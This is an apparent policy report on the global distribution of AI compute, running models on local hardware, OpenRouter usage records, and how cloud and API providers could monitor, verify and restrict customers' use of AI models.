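The medians for the five developers add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million, but many were still in transit, in storage or waiting for installation. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were in operation if chips take three months to go into service, or about 12 million if they take six.

If 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation, the five developers used about 38% of them. If only 12 million were, their share appears to be 51%, but that calculation is inconsistent because a longer installation delay would also reduce the number of working chips at Google and Meta. If their share of chips in operation is at the low end of Epoch's range, the five developers had about 5.6 million H100-equivalents, or 47%. The five therefore probably used less than half of the world's working capacity,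 though the margin is small if chips took six months to install.

The rest went to smaller AI developers, hosts of open-weight models, and uses such as recommendation systems, image and video generation, robotics and biology. Some of that capacity could switch to running large language models if customers paid enough.

The two leading renters, OpenAI and Anthropic, are likely to hold a growing share of the world's capacity. OpenAI's capacity quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled, and Epoch AI thinks Anthropic's was probably growing even faster. If the two companies started with a combined 20% share and it grew by a third each year, they would have about 40% after two and a half years. That could not continue for long unless chip production accelerated further. The five largest owners might gain or lose, depending on where OpenAI and Anthropic rent and how many chips they buy.

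### The Oxford census of cloud regions

Epoch AI's ownership data do not include location, and its separate list of large data centres covers only a minority of the world's chips. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins of Oxford and the Australian National University, instead examines what cloud companies offer in each country. In October 2023, the researchers checked the websites and customer interfaces of Amazon, Microsoft and Google from the United States, and Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China. They listed every cloud region (a group of linked data centres that customers can select) and recorded which Nvidia chips it offered. They also interviewed ten experts.

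The census found 187 regions in 39 countries, and 101 of those regions, in 30 countries, offered GPUs. A region can offer several types of chip, so the last three columns of this table overlap.

| Place | All regions | With GPUs | With H100 (newest) | With A100 (2020) | With V100 (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 | 22 | 8 | 18 | 17 |
| Mainland China | 36 | 27 | 0 | 9 | 19 |
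| European Union | 29 | 9 | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| Everywhere else | 95 | 43 | 0 | 13 | 38 |

The EU row adds up the census's figures for individual countries, which come to slightly less than its published EU total in some columns.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues sorted countries by the most advanced chip available there. The "Compute North" is the United States, China and 15 other countries with A100s or H100s, which are suitable for training. The "Compute South" is 13 countries with only V100s, which the researchers consider more useful for running models than for training them. All other countries are in the "Compute Desert", with no GPUs from the six providers studied. The researchers argue that a government in the North could require developers to have models audited before training them there, while one in the South could mainly control which models people run on local machines.

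The interviewees offered several explanations for this distribution. US export controls kept the newest chips out of China, and Nvidia's new chips may reach American customers before customers in other countries. Large AI developers also emerged in the United States, so cloud companies built their biggest clusters there, and developers elsewhere could use those clusters for training. The interviewees thought machines for running models needed to be closer to users. That applies to live speech, but hardly to ordinary chat.

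The categories are also dated. Many V100s could run the models of 2023, but hosts now serve the largest models on servers and racks of much newer chips. A country with only V100s could still run small models, but probably not the leading ones at a competitive price.

A region count can misrepresent capacity, because a region with a few old chips counts as much as one with tens of thousands of H100s. China had more regions than the United States, 27 to 22, although Chinese companies own only a small part of the world's capacity. Cloud companies keep the number of chips in each region confidential, and none of the interviewees would or could reveal it. The census also excluded TPUs, which make up most of Google's capacity, and private and government machines. Finland, for example, falls into the Desert because it had no GPU region, even though it hosts LUMI, a European supercomputer with 11,912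 AMD GPUs.

ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports a newer count from the same line of research, which found 225 cloud regions, 132 of them with AI accelerators, in 33 countries. Of those countries, 24 had infrastructure for training, compared with 17 in 2023. Part of the increase may be due to the new study's wider coverage, which includes nine providers. Most countries still have no such region.

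### China's share

According to Epoch AI, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, less than any of the four largest US hyperscalers. This figure includes Huawei's chips and those that Nvidia and AMD sold legally to Chinese customers, but not smuggled chips.

Smuggling could raise China's share of world capacity considerably. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and investigative reports account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is an estimate of what went undetected. The median would bring China's share to about 9%, and the high end to 13 or 14%. Chinese customers have legally bought only about 400,000 H100-equivalents of Nvidia's chips since 2022, so smugglers may well have supplied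 more.

In an earlier and even less certain estimate from 2025, two researchers put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, according to *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025), a release from the Washington think tank CNAS.

China's share of the world's AI capacity also depends on the unit of measurement. Europe 2031 reports a share of about 11.5% in gigawatts, compared with about 5% in H100-equivalents. The share is higher in gigawatts because Chinese chips use more power for the same arithmetic. Gigawatts are the better unit for planning power grids, but H100-equivalents usually give a closer, though still imperfect, estimate of how many users a country's machines could serve.

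According to Europe 2031, Europe has about 5% of capacity measured in gigawatts, but that figure is not strictly comparable with China's. The European figure counts data centres in Europe, whoever owns them, while the Chinese figure comes from Epoch's data on owners. A US company's data centre in France therefore counts towards Europe's share even if no European controls it.

The distribution of AI computing capacity could change quickly. The United Arab Emirates had three cloud regions in the 2023 census and no GPUs in any of them, yet projects announced there now total 5 GW, more than twice what Europe 2031 forecasts for all of Europe at the end of 2026. Some of these projects may never open. In Europe 2031's main forecast, the United States still has a little under 70% of world capacity in 2031.

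### The country of the chip and the country of its owner

All 187 regions in the Oxford census belong to US or Chinese companies, because the researchers chose three providers from each country. A provider must obey the laws of both its home country and the country where its data centre stands. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, for instance, American law enforcement can issue warrants for data that a US company holds abroad. Lehdonvirta and colleagues add that China's National Intelligence Law may reach beyond China's borders.

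The only region outside the United States with H100s was in the Netherlands. Dutch authorities could inspect that site or enforce Dutch law there, but the owner could still switch the service off, perhaps on orders from its own government.

A follow-up study from Oxford and Aalto universities, reposted in China as *人工智能计算主权*, looks at sovereignty in three ways: how much AI capacity stands on a country's territory, which country its owners come from, and which country supplied the chips. It covers nine cloud providers that together have about 70% of the world market. Independence is even harder to achieve when chip suppliers are counted, because a European company with its own data centre in Europe usually depends on Nvidia or another US company for accelerators.

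A chip's users may be from a different country than its owner or the data centre that houses it. Chinese companies reportedly rent advanced US chips in data centres outside China, a practice US export rules still allowed in early 2026. For example, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, is one of Oracle's AI cloud customers. Epoch AI counts Oracle's chips as Oracle's regardless of who rents them, so China's share of chip ownership understates how much computing power Chinese companies can use.

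### What the figures leave out

Epoch AI's totals cover data-centre chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei. They omit Meta's and Microsoft's custom chips, which Epoch considers few by comparison. They also omit consumer graphics cards, which matter little for a service with millions of users but can run smaller open-weight models at home, without a hyperscaler or cloud region.

Epoch's totals also exclude unsold chips. Nvidia held $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025, about 30% of a quarter's sales. But Epoch counts chips as soon as Nvidia records the sale, even if the buyer is a server maker that has not yet delivered them. An owner's total can therefore include chips that will not run a model for months.

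H100-equivalents also measure training capacity better than inference capacity. Epoch AI bases the conversion on a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, but the speed of generating tokens depends mainly on memory bandwidth. An H200 therefore counts as one H100, although its better memory lets it serve more long conversations. Two owners with the same number of H100-equivalents may be able to serve quite different numbers of users.

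Even a perfect count would not show how the chips are used. Epoch AI estimates the capacity available to each developer, but not how much of it is in use. Governments know little more unless they require companies to report. Norway now requires data-centre operators to register and provide basic details about their capabilities and workloads, according to Lehdonvirta and colleagues. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know what Chinese companies use chips for without know-your-customer checks or something similar.

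## Running models outside large data centres: tests and usage records

Gaming cards are missing from counts of AI chips, but they can run capable models. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that an RTX 5090, Nvidia's best gaming card, which cost under $2,500, could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier.

### Frontier performance on a gaming card

Epoch calculated how large a model the card's memory could hold, then compared benchmark scores for models below that size with the best scores of any model. It did not test the models on the card. Epoch set aside about 7 GB of the RTX 5090's 32 GB for the KV cache of an 8,000-token conversation and 2 GB for other software. It assumed 0.54 bytes per weight, which is typical of models compressed to 4 bits. That leaves room for about 40 billion weights. The older RTX 4090, with 24 GB, has room for about 27 billion.

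For each benchmark, Epoch fitted one trend line to the best small open models and another to the best models of any kind, then measured the average time between the two lines. The small open models lagged by 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. They lagged by 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and by 7.4 months on GPQA-Diamond, which tests graduate-level science. For example, EXAONE 4.0 32B, from the South Korean company LG, scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond in July 2025, one percentage point less than OpenAI's o1 had scored seven months earlier.

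On LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, the small models lagged the leading models by 12.4 months. This fits Epoch's warning that developers of small models often tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer than the lag in test scores. But the small models were catching up on LM Arena, gaining about 125 points a year while the leading models gained 80.

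The memory estimate overstates how large a reasoning model can fit, because these models write out long intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch notes that some produce 20,000 tokens on average, and the cache then takes up about 16 GB. That would leave room for only about 25 billion weights. Users can fit larger models by keeping some weights in the computer's ordinary memory or compressing them further, but the answers are then slower or worse.

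Epoch's 2026 data allow a rough update. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash is the hosted version of an open model with 35 billion weights, few enough to run on an RTX 5090. In February 2026 it scored 144.9 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. OpenAI's o3 had scored slightly higher, 147.3, in April 2025, so the small model was about ten months behind. This is weak evidence because it rests on one model whose score has a wide margin of error, but it gives no sign that the lag has grown much beyond a year.

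### The lag of the best open models

The best open-weight models are too large for a gaming card, but they are closer to the frontier than models that fit on one. Epoch AI found that they were an average of four months behind the best closed models between January and May 2026. For each day, Epoch identified the last date on which no closed model was clearly better than that day's best open model. It counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of calculations on resampled benchmark scores. When Epoch instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag was six months.

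For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 in April 2026. It scored 151.6, between two closed models from the previous November, GPT-5.1 (149.7) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5). Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 158.2.

The lag has grown slightly, if at all. Epoch AI put it at three months and about 7 ECI points for January 2023 to October 2025, compared with four months and 8 points in 2026. Both estimates may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot train for, and developers of closed models don't always release their best ones.

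Comparisons on a single date vary more. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the best open model on the Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.2, scored 51, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. NeuronFeed, summarising a report by Mozilla, later put the gap at four points, with Kimi K3 at 57 and Claude Opus 5 at 61. Closed developers have since released stronger models, so an average over several months is a better guide. Epoch's range of four to six months is the best available for 2026.

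### How many queries a small model can answer

Many users do not need the best model. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 models on about a million queries to find out how many of the queries a personal computer could handle. The researchers work at Stanford University and Together AI, a company that hosts open-weight models. Half of the queries were real prompts people had sent to ChatGPT. Almost all the rest were reasoning questions, and the remainder came from MMLU-Pro and another academic test.

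The paper counted a model as local if it used no more than 20 billion weights for each token. That definition includes gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with 120 billion weights in total. The model does not fit on a gaming graphics card, but at 4 bits per weight it fits in the 128 GB of memory of an Apple computer with an M4 Max chip.

The study's main result is that local models can answer 88.7% of the queries if the user has all of the models and always picks one that will answer correctly. The best single model, gpt-oss-120b, answered about 71%, Qwen3-14B answered 60% and Qwen3-4B just under 50%.

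Choosing among so many models inflates the result, especially on multiple-choice tests. MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so if 20 models guessed at random, at least one would be right

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88%

of the time. Real models do much better than guessing and tend to make the same mistakes, so luck explains only part of the gain. But the researchers themselves attribute one surprising result to this effect. The local models together beat the best cloud models on reasoning tests because the local group had more than 20 members and the cloud group had three.

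The 71% for a single model is therefore the more useful figure, but results varied widely by task. The best local model gave an acceptable answer to 88.9% of the ChatGPT prompts but only 64.9% of the reasoning questions. Even when any local model could be used, coverage fell to about 60% in architecture and engineering.

For the ChatGPT prompts, "acceptable" means that another language model judged the answer at least as good as one from Qwen3-235B, the leading open-weight model of August 2025. The test did not compare the answers with those of the best closed models. It also covered mainly single questions, whereas software agents read long files and take many steps, so a small error early on can spoil the rest. The researchers do report similar patterns in a smaller test of longer tasks.

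The improvement over time is easier to trust because it is measured with one model per year. The best local model of 2023 answered 23.2% of the queries, compared with 48.7% for the best of 2024 and 71.3% for the best of 2025. Larger memory explains part of the rise. The 2023 test used a card with 24 GB of memory, which could not have held gpt-oss-120b.

Data-centre chips also use less energy for the same work. When each chip handled one request at a time, Nvidia's B200 produced 1.6 to 2.3 times as many correct answers per unit of energy as the M4 Max. Processing 64 requests together raised the energy efficiency of cloud chips by a further factor of 11 to 20. If the two advantages multiply, a B200 processing 64 requests together produces roughly 18 to 46 times as many correct answers per unit of energy as an M4 Max handling one at a time.

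### A trillion weights on a workstation

Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, is a harder test for private hardware. Mistral offered a preview through its API on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. The model has about 1.05 trillion weights, which take up 525 GB at 4 bits each. For each token, it uses one expert that is always active and four of 128 others. Counts of the active weights range from 49 to 52 billion, so the machine must read about 25 GB per token.

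All the examples in Mistral's documentation use eight GPUs. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory, enough for the weights at 4 bits and about 115 GB of caches. But a single user who can accept slow replies can use any kind of memory, provided there is enough of it and it has the bandwidth to read 25 GB at a tolerable speed.

An M4 Max reads 546 GB a second, which would give 22 tokens a second, but its 128 GB holds less than a quarter of the model. A workstation with a server processor can hold 768 GB of ordinary memory. With 12 memory channels, each making 6.4 billion transfers of 8 bytes a second, its bandwidth is

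12 × 6.4 billion × 8 bytes = 614 GB per second.

Dividing peak bandwidth by 25 GB gives a limit of about 25 tokens a second. Erdil assumes that GPUs achieve 75% of their peak bandwidth. At the same share, the user would get about 18 tokens a second, close to the 20 to 22 that each DeepSeek customer received in February 2025.

Long prompts are a bigger problem. Processing 10,000 tokens takes about 10¹⁵ FLOP. If the workstation runs at 10 trillion FLOP a second, the user waits 100 seconds for the first word of the reply. Eight H100s at peak speed would need about an eighth of a second. Adding a GPU to the workstation would shorten the wait, though most of the weights would still have to stay in the slower memory.

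The cost per token depends almost entirely on how much the owner uses the machine. The table assumes that the workstation costs $20,000, lasts four years and draws 500 watts while generating text, with electricity at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. Memory has become much more expensive in 2026, so the workstation could cost more than that. The table compares the cost per token with the $2.19 per million output tokens that DeepSeek charged for R1 in early 2025. R1 uses 37 billion weights per token, so a host's costs for Mistral's model would be somewhat higher.

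| Output per day | Workstation, per year | Workstation, per million tokens | Hosted at R1's price, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | $5,005 | $1,371 | $8 |
| 100,000 tokens | $5,048 | $138 | $80 |
| 1.56 million tokens (nonstop) | $5,745 | $10 | $1,243 |

Even a workstation that runs constantly costs almost five times as much per token as the hosted service. Electricity alone costs $1.31 per million tokens, more than half the hosted price. Sharing the machine with a few colleagues would save little, as with DeepSeek-V3, because each token uses only one in 32 of the selectable experts.

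A law firm that must keep its files in the building, or a criminal group that doesn't want a host to read its prompts, could still afford the workstation. It would pay $5,000 a year for one slow copy of the model, about 3% of the annual rent for eight H100s at the March 2026 contract price.

### Volunteer networks

People who cannot afford a workstation can pool their gaming cards over the internet. The best-known attempt is Petals, which Borzunov and colleagues described in 2022. Each volunteer's computer holds a few consecutive layers of a model. A user's computer finds a chain of these computers that together hold all the layers, sends the data for each token along the chain and gets the result back. This is pipeline parallelism, with home internet connections in place of the links inside a data centre.

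Petals ran BLOOM, an open-weight model with 176 billion weights, at about one token a second. This was several times faster than a single gaming graphics card that had to load the model's layers one after another from ordinary memory. Its developers later reported up to six tokens a second for Llama 2 70B. Together, volunteers ran models that none of them could have run alone at a useful speed, although a hosted service was much faster.

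Such a network is slow mainly because of internet delay. Mistral Large 4 would need at least 17 RTX 5090s for the weights alone. At about 1.8 TB a second, the cards would spend 14 milliseconds reading the weights for each token. If each of the 17 hops took 50 milliseconds, the network would add 850 milliseconds, and the user would get just over one token a second. Faster cards would make almost no difference. Speculative decoding would help by reducing the number of trips along the chain.

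Limited bandwidth matters more for long prompts. Llama 3 70B passes about 16 KB per token from one layer to the next, which a 100-megabit connection can send in just over a millisecond. A prompt of 10,000 tokens produces 164 MB, which takes 13 seconds to send over each link in the chain.

Volunteers can also switch off their computers in the middle of a reply, return false results or try to reconstruct the text from the data they process. People who trust one another can avoid some of these problems by running a private network, but they need enough members with suitable graphics cards. A public network would be hard for any one company to shut down, but it is slower and less private than an ordinary workstation.

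### Dividing the work between device and server

A more common arrangement is to run easy requests on the device and hard ones on a server. When Apple introduced Apple Intelligence in 2024, a model with about 3 billion weights ran on the phone or computer and handled tasks such as summarising messages. Apple's software sent harder requests to a larger model on Apple's own servers, and could pass others to ChatGPT if the user agreed. A hosting company can't see requests that stay on the device, but Apple still chooses the model and can replace it in a software update.

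Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a system that split 80.2 million queries in one day between local machines and a server. Four small models ran on M4 Max computers, one request at a time, while Qwen3-235B ran on an H200 that processed 16 requests together. Assuming perfect prediction of which queries the small models could answer, the system sent 80.7% of all queries to the local machines and used 80% less energy than running every query on the server.

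Real software has to predict how hard a query is before a model answers it. If it predicted correctly for 80% of queries and sent the rest to the large model, it saved 64% of the energy and 59% of the cost. With 60% accuracy, it saved 48% and 45%.

As the researchers acknowledge, most of the saving came from using smaller models, since the local chips were less efficient than the server. A host could therefore save at least as much by running the same small models in its data centre, where it could also batch the requests. The H200's batch of 16 requests is also small for a large service. The simulation is good evidence for sending easy questions to small models, but it doesn't show that devices are the cheapest place to run those models unless the user has already paid for the device.

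Hybrid products also send the hardest queries to the data centre. Even with perfect routing, a fifth of the queries went to the server, and their share of the tokens could be larger because hard queries often need long answers. A host would see far fewer trivial requests but still most of those that need a strong model.

### What OpenRouter's records show

Records of actual use come mostly from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models through one account and passes their requests to the companies that run the models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of its traffic. At the time, OpenRouter served over 5 million developers and offered more than 300 models from over 60 providers.

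In 2025 most of this traffic went to closed models. They accounted for about 80% of the tokens and 96% of the revenue, according to Nagle (2025), in *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*, a summary of his study with the economist Daniel Yue. The closed models cost about six times as much on average, which matches the two shares, since

(0.8 × 6) / (0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1) = 96%.

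MIT Sloan says open models in the same study cost 87% less than closed ones, which would make closed models almost eight times as expensive.

Nagle and Yue found that developers often used a closed model even when an open one cost less and did better on benchmarks. They estimate that choosing on price and benchmark performance alone would have saved customers about $24.8 billion a year worldwide. Nagle suggests several reasons for this, including the effort of switching, trust in familiar brands, legal assurances from closed developers and worries about Chinese models.

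Benchmarks may also miss differences in quality. Open models do worse on private tests, so some developers who seemed to overpay may have found that the closed model worked better for them. The worldwide figure is a large extrapolation, because OpenRouter handles only about 1% of spending on model APIs. Nagle advises the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software.

Customers on OpenRouter paid more to use closed models, which only the developer and its chosen partners could run. Efficient hosting cannot explain this preference, because any host can batch requests for an open model, and those hosts already charged much less.

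NeuronFeed reports that open-weight models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from about a third in late 2025 to a majority in 2026, and that the top seven models by volume are now all open-weight. Tunguz, in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, puts the open share at 69.1%, counting only tokens whose model is named in the records. Tunguz is an investor who favours open models, but his figure agrees with Mozilla's.

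Open models could account for most of the tokens but only a minority of the spending. If closed models still cost six times as much per token, their 30.9% of the tokens would bring in about 73% of the revenue.

### Users missing from the records

OpenRouter's traffic is small. If OpenAI serves 250 million tokens a second, as Choi and colleagues report, it handles 100 trillion tokens in less than five days. OpenRouter's records do not include people who use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini in an app, or companies that buy directly from a developer or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Many of these customers have contracts with one supplier and software built around it, whereas OpenRouter's customers can change models with each request. People who care about price also have a particular reason to use OpenRouter. Open models' share of all hosted use is therefore probably well below 69%.

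Other omissions have the opposite effect, making the records understate the use of open-weight models. DeepSeek's own app and API run open-weight models, and their traffic need not pass through OpenRouter. The records also exclude companies that rent accelerators and load their own copies of a model.

None of these figures include private use on a laptop, gaming card or office server. Download counts are a poor substitute, because one person may download a model ten times and never use it, while a company may download it once and run it for thousands of employees. The available records don't show what share of all tokens comes from local use. That share is probably small, because a machine running at 20 tokens a second produces so few, but local use could account for a much larger share of users.

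### More hosts, or more hosting at home

Every open-weight token on OpenRouter came from a machine that a company ran for its customers. The rise in the open-weight share is therefore evidence that customers have a wider choice of hosts, but it is not evidence of a move away from data centres. The published shares count tokens by model, so they do not show whether dozens of hosts divide the traffic or a few receive most of it. Some of those hosts may rent their chips from the hyperscalers.

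Customers still benefit from a choice of hosts, because they can usually move to another one offering the same weights if their host raises its price or closes their account. Claude's customers can move only to sellers that Anthropic allows. For a government, more hosts mean more companies to regulate, though each can still monitor its customers and cut them off. No host can do this to someone running a local copy, which is why people often cite open weights as an objection to policies that rely on cloud companies.

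Publishing a model's weights does not always give everyone the right to host it. Mistral lets people modify Mistral Large 4 and use it commercially on their own hardware, but a company needs a separate licence to offer it as a service to others, according to news.at. Mistral can therefore decide which companies may compete with its own service. Such a condition is fairly easy to enforce against a host that has to advertise its models, but almost impossible against someone with a private copy.

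## Policy studies: what a compute provider can see, check and stop

### From concentration to control

Proposals to govern AI through data centres rest on an argument with five premises:

1. Using a powerful model requires hardware that few people have at home.
2. A limited number of identifiable companies own that hardware or rent it out.
3. Those companies can learn enough about their customers to recognise a use that someone wants to prevent.
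4. They can stop such a customer, and will do so by choice or on a government's orders.
5. The customer has no other way to run the same model or one nearly as good.

If all five hold, whoever controls the hosts controls the use of powerful models. The figures on cost and ownership support the first two for a service with millions of users, but much less so for a group that wants to run one copy, because that takes only a server or two and dozens of smaller companies own that many. Policy researchers have concentrated on what hosts can recognise and stop. Most of them were considering training, which occupies tens of thousands of chips for months, so their conclusions do not always apply to inference.

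### Four roles for a compute provider

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments should use compute providers as intermediaries, as they already use banks to detect money laundering and airlines to check passengers. It describes four roles for providers.

As a securer, the provider guards the building, updates the software built into its hardware and keeps customers' systems apart, which helps protect any model weights stored there. The authors think these measures, combined with good security on the customer's side, stop most opportunistic thieves but almost certainly not state-backed hackers.

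As a record keeper, the provider stores information about who used which chips and for how long. It already has most of this for billing. After an incident, the records could help investigators find out who was responsible.

A compute provider acting as a verifier checks customers' identities, the kind of work they run and how much computing power they use. As an enforcer, it can close an account, slow a customer's work or withhold capacity until a regulator approves.

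A compute provider can easily close an account, but it cannot easily stop one particular model from running on rented machines. According to Heim and colleagues, the provider would have to look at the customer's code or data to know which model was running. If a government banned a model, AWS could remove it from Bedrock but could not reliably find the copies that customers had loaded themselves.

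A provider can learn something about a customer's workload from its pattern of activity. Training a leading model keeps a huge number of chips steadily busy, with heavy traffic between them and little to the outside. A public inference service is busier by day than at night and constantly exchanges text with its users. In one research dataset of more than 3,000 jobs, software could distinguish AI workloads of ten different designs with 95% accuracy.

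Heim and colleagues warn that results may be worse in real data centres, where software and hardware vary more and some customers try to disguise their work. Even a 5% error rate could be too high. Suppose a provider examines 10,000 jobs, ten of which break a rule, and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would have to investigate about 500 legitimate jobs to find at most ten that break the rule.

### Know-your-customer checks

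*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes how identity checks could work. The provider would convert each customer's chip-hours into FLOP. It would have to verify the customer's identity before the total reached a threshold, set at roughly the amount used to train the leading models of the day.

The details a company must give include its legal status, its directors and its beneficial owners, meaning people who control it or own at least 25% of it. The provider checks the answers against official registers, asks what the computing power is for and reports high-risk customers to the government. Warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold leave time for the checks. A customer that reaches the threshold without passing the checks loses access.

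The scheme suits training because large orders are easy to notice. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP for training runs. About 38,000 H100s, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and running at 34% utilisation, would need 90 days to reach it. (Heim and colleagues put the number of chips at 60,000.) Anyone renting that many chips has to talk to a sales team. Egan and Heim expect most customers to be either far below the threshold or clearly above it, so few companies would face the full checks.

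The proposal leaves out inference, which such a threshold would fit badly. Even if its chips ran at peak speed all the time, a server with eight H100s would take almost 400 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. DeepSeek's whole service, at its average size in February 2025, would have taken 21 months.

A threshold low enough to cover a single server would also cover universities, start-ups and many ordinary businesses. Egan and Heim suggest a light identity check for every cloud customer and a thorough one for the largest. The light check is more useful for inference. It would at least record who rented the server, although a shell company might pass it.

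API customers are also hard to check. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that a host receives huge numbers of small requests, many generated by software, rather than a few long jobs from large customers. The account holder may be an app maker or an intermediary such as OpenRouter, in which case the host does not know who wrote the prompt.

Customers can also avoid attention by splitting their work between providers, much as some people divided their money among several accounts or days when US banks had to report transactions above $10,000. This slows down a training run, because the chips have to exchange so much data. Inference can be split with almost no drawback, since each user's request is independent of the others.

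Providers could compare customer lists to find customers who do this, using cryptographic methods that reveal only the shared names. They would first need to know that competition law allows it, and they would also need an incentive. US banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 and reports rose sharply.

### What each party can see

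The party that runs the model sees far more than the party that owns the chips or the building.

| Party | What it can normally see | What it normally cannot see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host of a model's API | Account, payment, prompts, outputs and token counts | The person behind another company's app | A single request or a whole account |
| Cloud company renting out machines | Customer's identity, payment, chip-hours, power use and volume of traffic | Prompts, outputs and which model is running | The rental |
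| Owner of the building | Tenant, total power use and heat | The tenant's customers and their work | Power and physical access |

One company may hold all three positions. Google, for instance, can read a prompt sent to Gemini in its own data centre, but it normally cannot read one that a customer sends to a private model on a machine rented from Google.

An API host can review only recent activity, because it deletes older records. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps its abuse-detection logs for 30 days by default, while Google keeps them for 90 days on its Vertex AI platform. OpenAI also lets some customers opt out of having their content stored. It can still filter those customers' requests as they arrive, but later investigators will have little content to review.

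A cloud company that rents out machines has to rely on indirect signs. It might notice a new server downloading 671 GB, the size of DeepSeek-V3 at 8 bits per weight, but many datasets are that large. The text a model generates adds very little network traffic. At about four bytes per token, all the text DeepSeek's service generated in a day came to roughly 670 GB, about the same as one download of the model.

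Power readings from individual machines can help identify the kind of work they do, and some research classifiers use only these readings. A landlord who reads only the main meter is unlikely to be able to identify the work, because a server with eight H100s accounts for about 0.1% of the power in a 10 MW building.

### Encryption and confidential computing

Ordinary encryption hides a prompt from everyone between the user's phone and the host. The host decrypts it because the model has to process the text. On rented machines, the customer's software decrypts it. The cloud company promises not to look except for maintenance or when the law compels it, but the customer has to trust that promise.

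Confidential computing replaces some of this trust with hardware. The processor keeps the program and its data in a protected area that the cloud company's software cannot read. Before sending anything secret, the customer asks for a report on the software in that area. The chip signs the report with a secret key, and the customer checks the signature. Nvidia's H100 and recent server processors from AMD and Intel offer this protection.

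Under confidential computing, a cloud company would still know who the customer is, how many chips the customer rents and how much data goes in and out, and it could still switch the machine off. The technology therefore weakens a provider's ability to recognise misuse much more than its ability to stop a customer.

The same technology could let a customer prove to regulators that it runs an approved model, or that the model passed a certain test, without revealing the weights or anyone's prompts. Heim and colleagues caution that nobody has fully tested these methods in commercial use. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that existing AI chips could withstand a determined, well-funded state.

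As of May 2026, none of the four API services that Ansari examined offered confidential inference, though Google rented out confidential machines. The companies running the leading closed models were therefore technically able to read most of what people sent them.

### Models on clouds their developers do not operate

When a developer lets a cloud company run its model, as on Amazon Bedrock, the developer may no longer be able to see the users. Someone planning an attack could split their requests between Amazon, Google and the developer itself. Each company would see only some of the requests unless they compared records.

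The cloud company may add its own controls. According to Ansari, Google checks for suspected child sexual abuse material in images that customers send to Anthropic's models on Vertex AI, separately from Anthropic's filters. It also keeps logs of prompts and responses for 60 days for certain powerful models, including Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, regardless of Anthropic's retention rules. A customer who reads only Anthropic's policies would not know about these controls.

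Two sets of controls can catch more misuse than one, but they also make it harder to write a rule that applies everywhere. AWS sells content filtering as a configurable product, OpenAI offers it as a free service that customers have to call separately, and Anthropic applies it on its own servers. A law that simply required "output filtering" would mean something different at each company.

A more basic problem arises when the provider and the developer are the same company or have close financial ties, as with Google and its own AI lab, or Amazon and Anthropic. Heim and colleagues point out that both then profit from rapid progress and have a strong incentive to hide violations. They recommend outside inspections, whistleblower protection and possibly licences for the providers themselves.

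### Controls that hosts already have

Ansari rated 20 ways of governing inference, using academic papers and documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS. Six monitor use, for instance by counting tokens. Seven produce evidence that the information from monitoring is true, and seven restrict use, for instance by limiting requests per minute.

The scale has four levels. The top level means a major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially. The second means two or three years of further work, the third means five to ten years of research, and the last means the mechanism exists only as an academic idea. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating.

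Fifteen of the 20 mechanisms reached the top level. Confidential inference and a method for classifying requests by which of a model's experts they activate were two or three years away. Mathematical proofs that a particular model produced an answer, and hardware certificates for each output, needed more research. Only energy monitoring of individual requests was at the lowest level.

The 15 mechanisms are based on commercial practices, but a regulator could not rely on all of them in their current form. A host that counts tokens for billing gets the top rating for usage accounting, even though nobody can tell from a token count whether a customer is writing a novel or malware. Developers' reports on their own models' capabilities also qualify, even if nobody independent has checked them.

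A second person, who rated seven randomly chosen mechanisms, agreed with Ansari on five and was one level more cautious on the other two. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.74 when small disagreements counted less than large ones and 0.53 when all disagreements counted equally. With only seven mechanisms, one more disagreement could have changed either number considerably, so the exact count of 15 deserves little weight.

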